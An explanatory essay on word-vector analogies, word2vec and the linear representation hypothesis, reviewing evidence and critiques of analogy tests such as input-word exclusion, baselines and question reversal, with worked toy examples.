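# Word-vector analogies, gender and sentiment axes, and the sentiment neuron as early evidence that concepts are linear directions

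## What would it mean for a concept to be a direction among word vectors?

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that a computer can compare, add and subtract words. In 2013 researchers found that this arithmetic could answer analogy questions. For example, subtracting the numbers for *man* from those for *king* and adding those for *woman* gives a result near the numbers for *queen*. Others later found axes in such embeddings along which words run roughly from male to female, or from unfavourable to favourable. In 2017 researchers found that a network trained to predict text one character at a time contained a single unit that tracked sentiment. Researchers now cite these results as early evidence that neural networks represent concepts as directions in space. How well the results support that claim depends on what "direction" means, and people have used the word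 for several properties that can occur without one another.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a page, and three fix a point in a room. We add and subtract vectors entry by entry, and this works the same way for lists of three hundred numbers, though nobody can picture the space.

The simplest way to get a vector for a word is to count the words that occur near it. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives counts from Wikipedia. *Pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times, *data* 8 times and *computer* twice, so if we count only these three words, the vector for *cherry* is (442, 8, 2). The vector for *digital* is (5, 1683, 1670), and for *information* it is (5, 3982, 3325). The method is based on an observation by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in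 similar surroundings.

To compare two vectors, one usually takes the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the dot product v · w. Then divide by the two lengths, where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by length matters because frequent words have larger counts, which alone would make their raw dot products larger. In the Wikipedia counts, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

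A count vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, and most of them are zero. The embeddings discussed here are much shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. They are also static, which means each word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. For example, *mouse* has the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the computer device.

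### How word2vec turns neighbours into vectors

The best-known program for making tables of word vectors is word2vec, which came out of Google in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes its two training tasks. In the continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) task, the model averages the vectors of the words around a gap (four on each side worked best) and predicts the missing word. It is called a "bag" of words because averaging discards word order. In the skip-gram task, the model takes one word and predicts the words near it, and training samples distant neighbours less often than close ones.

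Jurafsky and Martin walk through the common form of skip-gram with the phrase "lemon, a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch". Every word starts with random numbers. In fact it starts with two random vectors, one for when it is the target word and one for when it is a neighbour. Take *apricot* as the target and look two words to each side. That yields four true pairs, among them *apricot* with *jam*. For each true pair the program draws a few noise words at random from the vocabulary, say *aardvark*, and makes false pairs. It then estimates the probability that a word with neighbour vector c really occurred near a target with vector w:

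P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · w))

A large dot product gives a probability near 1, and a large negative one gives a probability near 0. Training shifts the vectors a little so that P rises for *apricot* and *jam* and falls for *apricot* and *aardvark*, with larger shifts where the estimate was further off. Then it moves on to the next word, through the whole corpus. At the end the prediction task has served its purpose, and people keep only the vectors. (The first version of word2vec used a tree built over the vocabulary in place of noise words, which came in a follow-up the same year.)

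Training pulls words that appear near the same words towards the same neighbour vectors, so they end up close together even if they never occur in the same sentence. The window size, which is a setting, determines how many words on each side count as near. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment by Levy and Goldberg in which a window of two words on each side put *Hogwarts* nearest to other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, while a window of five put it nearest to *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*.

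GloVe, a rival method from 2014, fits its vectors to co-occurrence counts from the whole corpus, while word2vec processes the text one window at a time.

Neither word2vec task explicitly involves analogies, gender or any other relation between words, which is a large part of why the 2013 result surprised people. But Mikolov and colleagues wanted architectures that would keep the linear regularities they had already seen, and they compared candidates by their accuracy on analogy questions. Analogies therefore helped them decide which kind of training to recommend.

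### A parallelogram that closes exactly

Here are four invented vectors of three numbers each:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (0.2, 0, 0.9) |
| woman | (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) |
| king | (1, 0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0.3, 0) |

One can read the first number as something like royalty and the second as femaleness. The third has no obvious name. The offset between two words is the difference of their vectors. *Woman* minus *man* is (0, 0.3, 0), and *queen* minus *king* is also (0, 0.3, 0). Since the two offsets are equal, the four words sit at the corners of a parallelogram, and the sum from the analogy comes out exactly:

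king − man + woman = (1 − 0.2 + 0.2, 0 − 0 + 0.3, 0 − 0.9 + 0.9) = (1, 0.3, 0) = queen

The offsets agree perfectly even though *king* and *man* are far apart, with a cosine of only 0.22. In the simplest case, gender would be a direction if the same offset led from every male word to its female counterpart.

Real word vectors are never this tidy. They have hundreds of dimensions, no two offsets match exactly, and the sum doesn't coincide with any word's vector, so one looks for the nearest word. Gender also wouldn't occupy a single coordinate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to a word embedding, undo it in the next weights, and have an identical model whose individual coordinates are totally different. Individual coordinates of a word embedding therefore have no special significance,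 and it makes more sense to look for a concept in a direction, such as the difference between *man* and *woman*. Other parts of a network do give individual coordinates a special role, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. A concept there may line up with one coordinate, and people then speak of a neuron for that concept. Such a neuron is still a direction, because it corresponds to a coordinate axis.

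### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues gave the general idea its lasting name, the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal vectors. In their paper's account, the vector for an input is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In the invented table, *queen* is 1 times a royalty direction plus 0.3 times a femaleness direction. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from features to vector has to be linear. The paper lists the *king* and *queen* arithmetic first among its motivating findings, with a "but see" citation to contrary work.

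*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's name to a 1976 cognitive science paper about how people place numbers along an imagined line. It counts five works using the name up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The survey also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. A single feature represented in another way would refute the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failing feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the test data.

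### Offsets, readouts and interventions

"Linear" can mean different things, even for one feature in one model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings, which amount to the following.

- **Parallel offsets.** Word pairs in the same relation differ by vectors that point the same way, as *woman* minus *man* and *queen* minus *king* do in the table.
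- **Linear readout.** A weighted sum of a vector's numbers, compared with a cut-off, recovers the concept. Researchers call a readout fitted for this purpose a probe.
- **Intervention.** Adding the direction to a vector inside a working model changes what the model does, for example which pronoun it produces. This also goes by the name of steering.

Park and colleagues write that it is not clear in advance how these three relate. They then prove links between them for a model's final layer, under stated conditions. Without such conditions, small changes to the invented table are enough to make the three differ.

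Word pairs can have parallel offsets even when no readout separates the male words from the female ones. Suppose we add *uncle* at (0.6, 0.6, 0.45) and *aunt* at (0.6, 0.9, 0.45). Their offset is (0, 0.3, 0), the same as in the other two pairs. If a weighted sum scored every female word above every male one, the score would rise by the same positive amount from the male to the female word in each pair. The point halfway between *woman* and *queen* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.45), and its score is the average of theirs. *Uncle* lies exactly one offset beyond that point, so it would score above that average and therefore above at least one of the two words. This means no weighted sum with a cut-off can sort the six words by gender. The parallel offsets guarantee only that, if we are told two words form a pair, we can tell which is the female one.

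A readout can also work when the analogy fails. If *queen* in the original four-word example is moved to (0.4, 0.3, 0.8), a cut-off of 0.15 on the second number still sorts the words without error. But *queen* minus *king* is now (−0.6, 0.3, 0.8), which has a cosine of only 0.29 with *woman* minus *man*, and the analogy sum lands far from *queen*. Readouts can be even easier to find in high dimensions. With 300 numbers per word, some weighted sum will split almost any 301 words into any two groups, meaningful or not. A readout is therefore evidence only when it works on words that were not used to fit it.

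Neither property determines what an intervention would do. A static embedding is a table of vectors, so an intervention can only change the behaviour of something that uses them. Suppose a small network takes a word's vector and outputs "he" or "she", but gives the vector's second number a weight of zero. Adding (0, 0.3, 0) to *king* then changes nothing in the output, even though the offsets remain parallel and the readout remains perfect. Lee and colleagues treat this as the difference between forming a representation and using it, and they say that much of the literature conflates the two. The same distinction applies to systems that control robots. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that a step along a probe's direction changes the probe's reading but does not account for how the part of the network that produces the robot's movements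 will respond.

An intervention can succeed without showing how the concept was stored. Suppose every word has a fourth number, which is always zero, and the network outputs "she" only when that number exceeds 0.15. Without intervention, the network outputs "he" for every word. Adding 0.3 to the fourth number changes the output to "she" for any word. Yet no two words differ along that direction, so no offset points along it and no readout could use it. The other three numbers might contain nothing about gender.

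*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that even when all the properties hold together, the offset, the probe's weights and the steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, because they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we replace the first number of every word in the original table with the sum of its first and second, *woman* becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.9), *queen* becomes (1.3, 0.3, 0), and the two male words don't change. The parallelogram still closes, and the second number still reads off gender, with weights (0, 1, 0). But the offset is now (0.3, 0.3, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe's weights, although the two pointed the same way before the change.

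Yao and colleagues find the same looseness in published work. One study of how chat models refuse requests added a difference vector to the model's activations at its full length, which affects the result. It also rescaled the vector to a standard length and removed that direction from the activations, an operation that doesn't depend on the vector's original length. The study counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

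Cosines depend on the coordinates too. In the altered table, the cosine between *woman* and *queen* rises from 0.29 to 0.52, although parallel offsets stay parallel. In word2vec, a matching change to the neighbour vectors would leave every dot product c · w, and so every prediction, unchanged. So fitting the text does not by itself determine the cosines, which the analogy tests measure.

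## What did the 2013 analogy experiments show?

Forty years before word2vec, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973) that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram. They assumed that concepts are points in a mental space, and that someone completing "A is to B as C is to what?" looks for the concept nearest to the ideal point, C + B − A. To test this, they used a space that Nancy Henley had made for thirty mammals. Henley had asked people to rate the difference between the animals in every possible pair from 0 to 10. A scaling program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances fitted the ratings.

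Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students thirty problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four animals to choose from at increasing distances from the ideal point. Students chose the nearest animal first 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In another experiment, they taught students three invented animals only through analogy problems. The students then rated how much each invented animal differed from the real ones, and these ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in Henley's space.

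The model attracted little attention afterwards, according to Peterson, Chen and Griffiths in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020). But they mention a 1993 study of analogies between occupations, in which a simpler rule, that people just pick something close to either B or C, predicted people's choices better than the parallelogram did. Much the same rival explanation came up again for word vectors.

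Computational linguists took a different approach and represented pairs of words. Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) distinguishes attributional similarity, between two words such as *dog* and *wolf*, from relational similarity, between two pairs such as *dog* : *bark* and *cat* : *meow*. His program searched a large corpus for text patterns connecting the two words in each pair, then compared pairs by how often each pattern occurred. He tested it on 374 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In one question, the correct match for *mason* : *stone* is *carpenter* : *wood*. The program answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of about 57% for college applicants and 20% for guessing among five options.

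Turney also checked how many of these questions a program could answer without considering relations. Similarity between single words is enough for *mason* : *stone* :: *carpenter* : *wood*, because masons are like carpenters and stone is like wood, but it isn't enough for *traffic* : *street* :: *water* : *riverbed*. The best measure of word similarity scored 35%, well above guessing but below the 47% of an earlier and simpler program that compared relations. This kind of baseline is useful, but the word2vec paper doesn't include one.

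### Analogies from a recurrent network

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, returned to vectors for single words, which they took from a recurrent language model. This is a network that reads text one word at a time and predicts the next word. Its hidden layer feeds back into itself, so the layer's state after each word also depends on earlier words. Each word in the vocabulary has its own set of weights leading into the hidden layer, and they used those weights as the word's vector. The training text was 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

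They wrote 8,000 questions about grammar. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, give examples such as *good* : *best* :: *smart* : *smartest* for adjectives and *work* : *worked* :: *accept* : *accepted* for verbs. The noun questions cover plurals and possessives. Levy and Goldberg also gave the answering method its usual name, 3CosAdd. For a question a : a* :: b : b*, where b* is the missing word, the method returns

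b* = the word w with the highest cos(w, a* − a + b)

The search covers the whole vocabulary except a, a* and b. Excluding these three words raises the scores considerably. For *big* : *biggest* :: *small* : ?, the nearest remaining word should be *smallest*.

For comparison, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig trained vectors on the same text with latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a large table of word counts into a short vector for each word. The two methods answered these shares of the grammar questions correctly:

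| Numbers per word | Latent semantic analysis | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| 320 | 16.5% | 28.5% |
| 640 | 11.3% | 34.7% |
| 1,600 (several networks combined) | – | 39.6% |

The 640-number network vectors were much more accurate on verb questions (54.8%) than on noun questions (25.2%) or adjective questions (21.0%).

### Ranking pairs by direction alone

The same researchers also tested meaning with a task from SemEval, a competition for language software. In *Measuring Degrees of Relational Similarity* (2012), programs judge how similar the relation in one word pair is to the relation in another. Levy and Goldberg illustrate it with *king* : *crown* and *police* : *badge*, which are examples of one relation. A program has to rank *wife* : *ring* against several dozen other pairs by how well each fits that relation. It receives all the pairs, so it never has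 to find a word. The recurrent network's vectors had the best average score over 69 relations among those compared, and longer vectors did better than shorter ones.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig did not use 3CosAdd here, although their paper doesn't mention the change. Levy and Goldberg worked this out from their own trials and confirmed it by writing to them. The method for the ranking test was to compute

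cos(b* − b, a* − a)

which is the cosine between the two offsets. It measures directly how parallel the pairs are and ignores how far apart the words lie. Levy and Goldberg call it PairDirection.

Levy and Goldberg then tried both methods on both kinds of test, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. PairDirection scored 44.8% at ranking pairs, compared with 38.5% for 3CosAdd. On the 8,000 grammar questions, where the answer can be any word in the vocabulary, PairDirection scored 9.3% and 3CosAdd scored 54.0%. They attributed PairDirection's low score to the many words that lie in roughly the right direction. For *man* : *woman* :: *king* : ?, a search by direction alone is likely to find words for female things unrelated to royalty.

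So 3CosAdd must be using something besides direction, and a little algebra shows what it is. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig scaled every word vector to length 1. The cosine between a candidate w and the sum a* − a + b is then their dot product divided by the length of the sum. That length is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. One can therefore rank the candidates by

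cos(w, a*) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, b)

and get the same answer. This means 3CosAdd looks for a word that is similar to *woman* and to *king* and dissimilar to *man*. Parallel offsets help a candidate to score well, but so does being very close to one of the words in the question.

Levy and Goldberg give an example in which closeness to one word leads to the wrong answer. For *London* : *England* :: *Baghdad* : ?, the method returned *Mosul*, an Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. *Iraq* is slightly more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, with a cosine of 0.153 against 0.130. But *Mosul* is much more similar to *Baghdad*, at 0.755 against 0.631, and this larger difference decided the result.

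### How the Google test set was built

For the word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues made a broader set than the grammar questions, with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. It is now usually called the Google test set. The semantic questions cover five relations: capitals of well-known countries, capitals of countries in general, currencies, the states that American cities are in, and male and female counterparts such as *brother* and *sister*. The other nine relations are syntactic and include comparatives, past tenses, plurals, adverbs formed from adjectives, and opposites formed with a prefix, such as *ethical* and *unethical*.

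Each question joins two word pairs from a list compiled by hand for a single relation. For example, *Chicago* : *Illinois* and *Stockton* : *California* make one question. A list of 68 American cities with their states gave about 2,500 questions. Each city appears in more than seventy of them on average, so one badly placed vector can cause dozens of errors. The questions are therefore far from independent, and the total of 19,544 makes the test look larger than it is.

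An answer counts as correct only if the nearest word is exactly the expected one, so a synonym is an error. Mikolov and colleagues thought a score of 100% was probably impossible because their models have no information about how words are built. For example, word2vec stores *quick* and *quicker* as separate entries and doesn't use their similar spelling. The test also contains only single words, so it excludes multi-word names such as *New York*.

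*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) points out that the Google analogy questions don't capture degrees of relational similarity. As Turney and the SemEval organisers understood it, some word pairs are better examples of a relation than others, but each Google question has a single correct answer. This made scores easy to compare, and the test became one of the most popular benchmarks for word vectors.

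### Simpler networks did better

Mikolov and colleagues used the test to compare four ways of producing word vectors. All four models trained on the same 320 million words and produced vectors of 640 numbers.

| Model | Semantic questions | Syntactic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The feedforward network predicts a word from the eight words before it. Like the recurrent network, it has a hidden layer that applies a nonlinear function. Mikolov and colleagues left this layer out of the two word2vec models, CBOW and skip-gram, to save computation, though they expected that the simpler models might represent the data less precisely. The simpler models did better overall on the analogy questions and needed far less computation to train. The recurrent network had taken about eight weeks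 to train on a single processor.

Mikolov and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network did worst because its word vectors feed directly into a nonlinear layer. CBOW and skip-gram have no nonlinear layers, but they also differ from the two older networks in other ways. For example, they use the words on both sides of a position, while the older networks use only the words before it. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether the lack of nonlinear layers made them arrange their words more linearly.

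The scores also depended heavily on the amount of text and the length of the vectors. Mikolov and colleagues tested CBOW on questions made only of common words. When they increased the training text from 24 million to 783 million words, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 23.2% with vectors of 50 numbers, and from 24.0% to 50.4% with vectors of 600. Their best results came from vectors of 1,000 numbers trained on six billion words of Google News. Skip-gram then reached 65.6% overall, with 66.1% on the semantic questions and 65.1% on the syntactic ones. CBOW reached 63.7% overall, and its semantic score had risen to 57.3%, which removed most of skip-gram's large advantage on semantic questions.

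Word vectors published earlier by other groups scored only 1.8% to 12.3% overall on the same test. Most had few dimensions and were trained on much less text, so it's hard to say how much of the gap was due to the training method. Still, the low scores show that having word vectors isn't enough to do well on analogy questions.

### Why the result impressed people

Nobody had trained the vectors on analogies, and the questions don't specify the relation between the words. A person who reads *Athens* : *Greece* :: *Oslo* : ? has to work out the relation before applying it. With the vectors, one subtraction and one addition seemed to do both.

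The scores were also far above chance, even at 35%, but chance is a very weak baseline. A program choosing at random from 82,000 words would be right about once in 82,000 questions. Word vectors place related words close together by design, so a program that used only closeness to *Oslo* would already have a short list of plausible answers. Turney's 35% on the SAT questions came from this kind of similarity.

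*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) argues that the grammatical questions require very little analogical reasoning. Given *try* : *trying* and the made-up verb *zoop*, anyone will answer *zooping* without knowing what the word means. This is a fair objection to treating the test as a measure of human-like reasoning, but a weaker objection to the claim about vectors. A person works out *zooping* from the spelling, which word2vec never sees. If the vectors for *read* and *reading* differ in the same way as those for *think* and *thinking*, the model must have learned this from how people use the words.

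### What the authors claimed

Mikolov and colleagues claimed that their vectors capture many "linear regularities" among words, and that simple arithmetic can recover them with good accuracy. They credited the *king* and *queen* example to the earlier paper. Their table of relations, with three example answers for each, contains many mistakes. Given *big* : *bigger*, the vectors produced *larger* for *small*. Given *copper* : *Cu*, they produced the right symbols for zinc and gold but gave *plutonium* for uranium. Given *Microsoft* : *Ballmer*, the company and its chief executive at the time, they gave *Yahoo* for Google. Mikolov and colleagues estimated that the answers in this table would score only about 60% by exact matching.

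In the 2013 experiments, using the average offset of ten word pairs instead of the offset of one pair raised the accuracy of the best models by about ten percentage points. This result is better evidence for a shared direction than any single example. The improvement would be expected if each offset combined a part common to the whole relation with a part peculiar to the two words, since averaging keeps the common part and cancels much of the rest. The improvement also implies that the offset of a single pair, such as *woman* minus *man*, is a noisy estimate of any general direction.

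In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and his colleagues expected vectors with these properties to improve machine translation, information retrieval and question answering. They believed that vectors with higher analogy scores would also be more useful in some applications. The only other task they tested was choosing the missing word in 1,040 sentences, with five options for each. Skip-gram alone chose correctly 48.0% of the time, slightly below the 49% scored by a method based on latent semantic analysis. Combined with recurrent networks, it reached 58.9%, the best result at the time. They left a comparison with Turney's method from *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005) for future work.

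Mikolov and colleagues did not claim that neural networks in general represent concepts as directions. Their evidence for parallel offsets is indirect, because they counted correct answers and did not report the angles between offsets. They did not fit a readout for gender or any other concept, or add an offset inside a working model to see whether its output changed. They noted in a parenthesis that their search discards the question words, but gave no scores for a search that keeps them.

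## What happens when the input words may be answers?

In the invented table of *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, the analogy sum was exactly equal to *queen*. A modest mismatch between the offsets can change the answer. Suppose *queen* moves from (1, 0.3, 0) to (0.9, 0.35, 0.4), while *king* stays at (1, 0, 0), *man* at (0.2, 0, 0.9) and *woman* at (0.2, 0.3, 0.9). We also put *uncle* and *aunt* back at (0.6, 0.6, 0.45) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.45). The sum king − man + woman is still (1, 0.3, 0). This table gives each word's cosine with that sum, with *king* alone, and with the result of going the wrong way, king − woman + man:

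| Word | king − man + woman | king alone | king − woman + man |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| queen | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| uncle | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| aunt | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| woman | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| man | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The word nearest to the sum is *king*, so 3CosAdd returns *queen* only because it excludes the three input words. With those words excluded, *queen* also ranks first in the other two columns. A program that ignored *man* and *woman*, or that subtracted the offset instead of adding it, would therefore give the same correct answer.

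### How often the sum is nearest to an input word

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, checked for both problems in real vectors. He used three sets of skip-gram vectors trained on the same collection of web pages and Wikipedia text. The sets differed only in window size, which was two, five or ten words on each side. He tested them on the Google test set and scored each of its 14 relations separately.

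With the window of five and no words barred, the nearest word to a* − a + b was b in 93% of cases, a* in 5%, and a in none. Some other word was nearest in the remaining 2%, though nearly all the correct answers were among those other words. With the input words barred, the same vectors scored 60%.

The size of the drop depends on the embedding. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, ran the Google questions on published GloVe vectors of several lengths. With 300 numbers per word, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 19.4% when she allowed the input words. With 50 numbers per word, it fell only from 46.2% to 30.4%. The longer vectors scored higher only when the input words were excluded, so this rule can change which embedding looks best. When the search returned an input word, it returned b 99% of the time. The SemEval scores didn't change, because that test doesn't involve searching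 for a word.

Rogers and colleagues called the version of 3CosAdd that allows input words as answers "honest" 3CosAdd, and ran it on BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set of 2016. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four equal groups: inflections (*student* : *students*), derivations (*mad* : *madness*), lexicographic relations such as synonyms, and encyclopedic relations such as capitals. With their GloVe vectors, accuracy was 26.1% when the input words were barred and 6.0% when they were allowed. For inflections, the easiest group, it fell from 59.5% to 10.5%.

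They also counted how often the correct answer was among the first three words, which was 38.8% of questions under the usual rule and 34.0% when input words could be answers. For the first five words, the figures were 44.2% and 43.0%. So the correct word is often right behind one or two input words. This makes the result with input words allowed look less damning, but it doesn't show that the offset put the correct word there. In the invented table, *queen* is also right behind *king* when we ignore the offset.

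Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, repeated the comparison on BATS with six embeddings. Two of these, dict2vec and Numberbatch, draw on dictionaries or other knowledge sources as well as text. Another two are the tables of fixed vectors at the input of BERT and GPT-2, which are transformer language models. Each cell gives the percentage correct with the input words barred, then with them allowed:

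| Embedding | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 → 9.9 | 15.8 → 0.5 | 19.8 → 20.3 | 6.3 → 0.6 |
| GloVe | 64.5 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 2.2 | 28.1 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 0.8 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 → 0.1 | 12.7 → 0.0 | 16.2 → 5.0 | 3.0 → 0.6 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 → 22.6 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 5.6 → 6.6 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 → 1.8 | 28.8 → 22.9 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 1.5 |
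| GPT-2 | 11.9 → 1.9 | 35.9 → 24.8 | 1.4 → 5.0 | 0.3 → 1.1 |

Inflections show a large drop for every embedding, but a few scores in the last two columns rise, probably because some BATS questions have an input word as their correct answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example *snow* : *white* :: *sugar* : ?, where the answer is again *white*, which the usual rule excludes. They found the same problem in the relations between countries and languages, animals and their young, and animals and their shelters. It also shows up in their GloVe results, where accuracy was 60.4% when a* and b* had a cosine between 0.7 and 0.8, but only 10.0% when the cosine was above 0.9.

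### Answering with part of the question missing

Even if one accepts input exclusion, a high score might not depend on the offset. Linzen tested this with three simple baselines, all of which bar the input words:

- Ignore a and a*, and return the nearest neighbour of b.
- Ignore only a, and return the word nearest to a* + b.
- Go in the opposite direction, and return the word nearest to b − (a* − a).

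For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was the correct answer 70% of the time. Given *banana* : *bananas* :: *cat* : ?, a program could usually ignore the first two words and return the word closest to *cat*. According to Rogers and colleagues, 3CosAdd improved on this by only about ten percentage points. Subtracting the singular-to-plural offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore shows mainly that a noun's plural is close to its singular.

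Other relations gave better evidence. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as *bad* : *worst*, so success there depends much more on using the whole question. Taking a* into account usually helped as well, since a* + b beat the neighbour of b in ten of the 14 relations. 3CosAdd itself beat the baselines in every relation, though by very different margins. Linzen gives these overall scores and leads for his three sets of vectors:

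| Window (words each side) | 3CosAdd | Lead over neighbour of b | Lead over a* + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The vectors with the smallest window had the lowest score and the largest leads because the neighbour of b alone was right less often. Subtracting the leads from the scores puts its accuracy at about 11% with a window of two and about 24% with a window of five. The vectors that score worst on the usual measure therefore give the most evidence of consistent offsets.

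The overall scores are similar, but the scores on individual relations also differ widely. On questions such as *decrease* : *decreases*, the window of two scored 0.70 and the window of ten scored 0.44. On American cities and their states, the window of two scored 0.42 and the window of ten scored 0.68. Relations also have very different numbers of questions (4,524 for capitals in general, 506 for male and female counterparts), so a total over all questions mostly reflects the relations with the most questions.

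### Reversing the questions

If *debug* : *debugging* :: *scream* : ? has the answer *screaming*, then *debugging* : *debug* :: *screaming* : ? has the answer *scream*. Reversing the question flips the signs of both offsets, which leaves the angle between them unchanged. A test that measured only how parallel the offsets are should therefore give the same score in both directions.

In Linzen's experiment, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points after reversal. The largest drop was for American cities, from 0.69 to 0.17. Part of that drop occurred because Chicago is in one state, but Illinois contains many cities and a reversed question accepts only one of them. Accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for the capitals of well-known countries, where this explanation doesn't apply because each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country.

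The drop must come from the other words near the answer, because reversal also leaves the similarity between b and b* unchanged. The correct answer can be equally close in both directions, but in one of them more words may be closer still. Linzen found that reversal tended to change 3CosAdd's results most on the relations where it changed the nearest-neighbour baseline most, with a correlation of 0.72. The baseline doesn't use the offset, so this is good evidence that the arrangement of neighbouring words accounts for part of the score.

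### Why b usually wins

With word vectors of length 1, 3CosAdd ranks each candidate w by cos(w, a*) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, b). If the input words may be answers, b scores 1 + cos(b, a*) − cos(b, a), and a* scores 1 + cos(a*, b) − cos(a*, a). So b beats a* whenever a is more similar to a* than to b. This is usually true for inflections, since *banana* is closer to *bananas* than to *cat*. It is less often true for countries and capitals, because a country name can be closer to other country names than to its own capital. This fits the results of Rogers and colleagues, who allowed input words as answers and found that a* was sometimes the nearest word for derivations and encyclopedic relations, though in under 30% of cases. The word a is unlikely to win, because the formula subtracts its similarity to itself, which is 1.

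The same formula explains errors that remain after exclusion, such as *Mosul* for *Iraq*. Levy and Goldberg also found that some wrong answers kept recurring. For questions about American cities and their states, the city *Fresno* was the wrong answer 82 times. Wrong answers that occurred at least ten times for the same relation made up 39% of the errors with word2vec vectors.

To keep one cosine from dominating, they proposed multiplying and dividing instead of adding and subtracting. Their method, 3CosMul, returns the word w with the highest

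cos(w, a*) × cos(w, b) / (cos(w, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The formula is roughly like adding logarithms of the cosines, which gives more weight to differences between small values. With the cosines for the Baghdad question, *Iraq* now scores 0.736 and *Mosul* 0.691. Word vectors can have negative cosines, so for word2vec they first changed each cosine x to (x + 1)/2. With that change, the same cosines give *Mosul* the higher score again, 0.87 to 0.83. The repair is therefore weaker for word2vec than the example suggests.

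On word2vec vectors, 3CosMul raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.1% on the 8,000 grammar questions and from 62.7% to 66.7% on the Google test set. On long vectors made directly from co-occurrence statistics, where no cosine is negative, it raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both sets. Linzen found an average gain of only three points for his skip-gram vectors. 3CosMul also depends somewhat less on excluding the input words. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, it scored 26.7% on BATS with the input words excluded and 15.0% with them allowed, while 3CosAdd scored 6.0% with them allowed.

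PairDirection, which ignores closeness, can't return b, because b − b is zero and has no direction. But it did badly on the Google test set too, scoring 14.5%. The correct offsets may still have something in common. Fournier and colleagues point out that knowing a pair isn't the most parallel in the whole vocabulary doesn't help much in deciding how much parallelism would be meaningful.

### Splitting the score into three parts

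Fournier and colleagues separated the contribution of closeness from that of direction. Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. Leaving aside the division by vector lengths, the score of the correct answer is the dot product of b + o_a with b*. Since b* equals b + o_b, this expands to

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b* reflects within-pair similarity, and o_a · o_b reflects how parallel the offsets are. The remaining term, o_a · b, doesn't involve b*, so it can't help distinguish the right answer from a wrong one.

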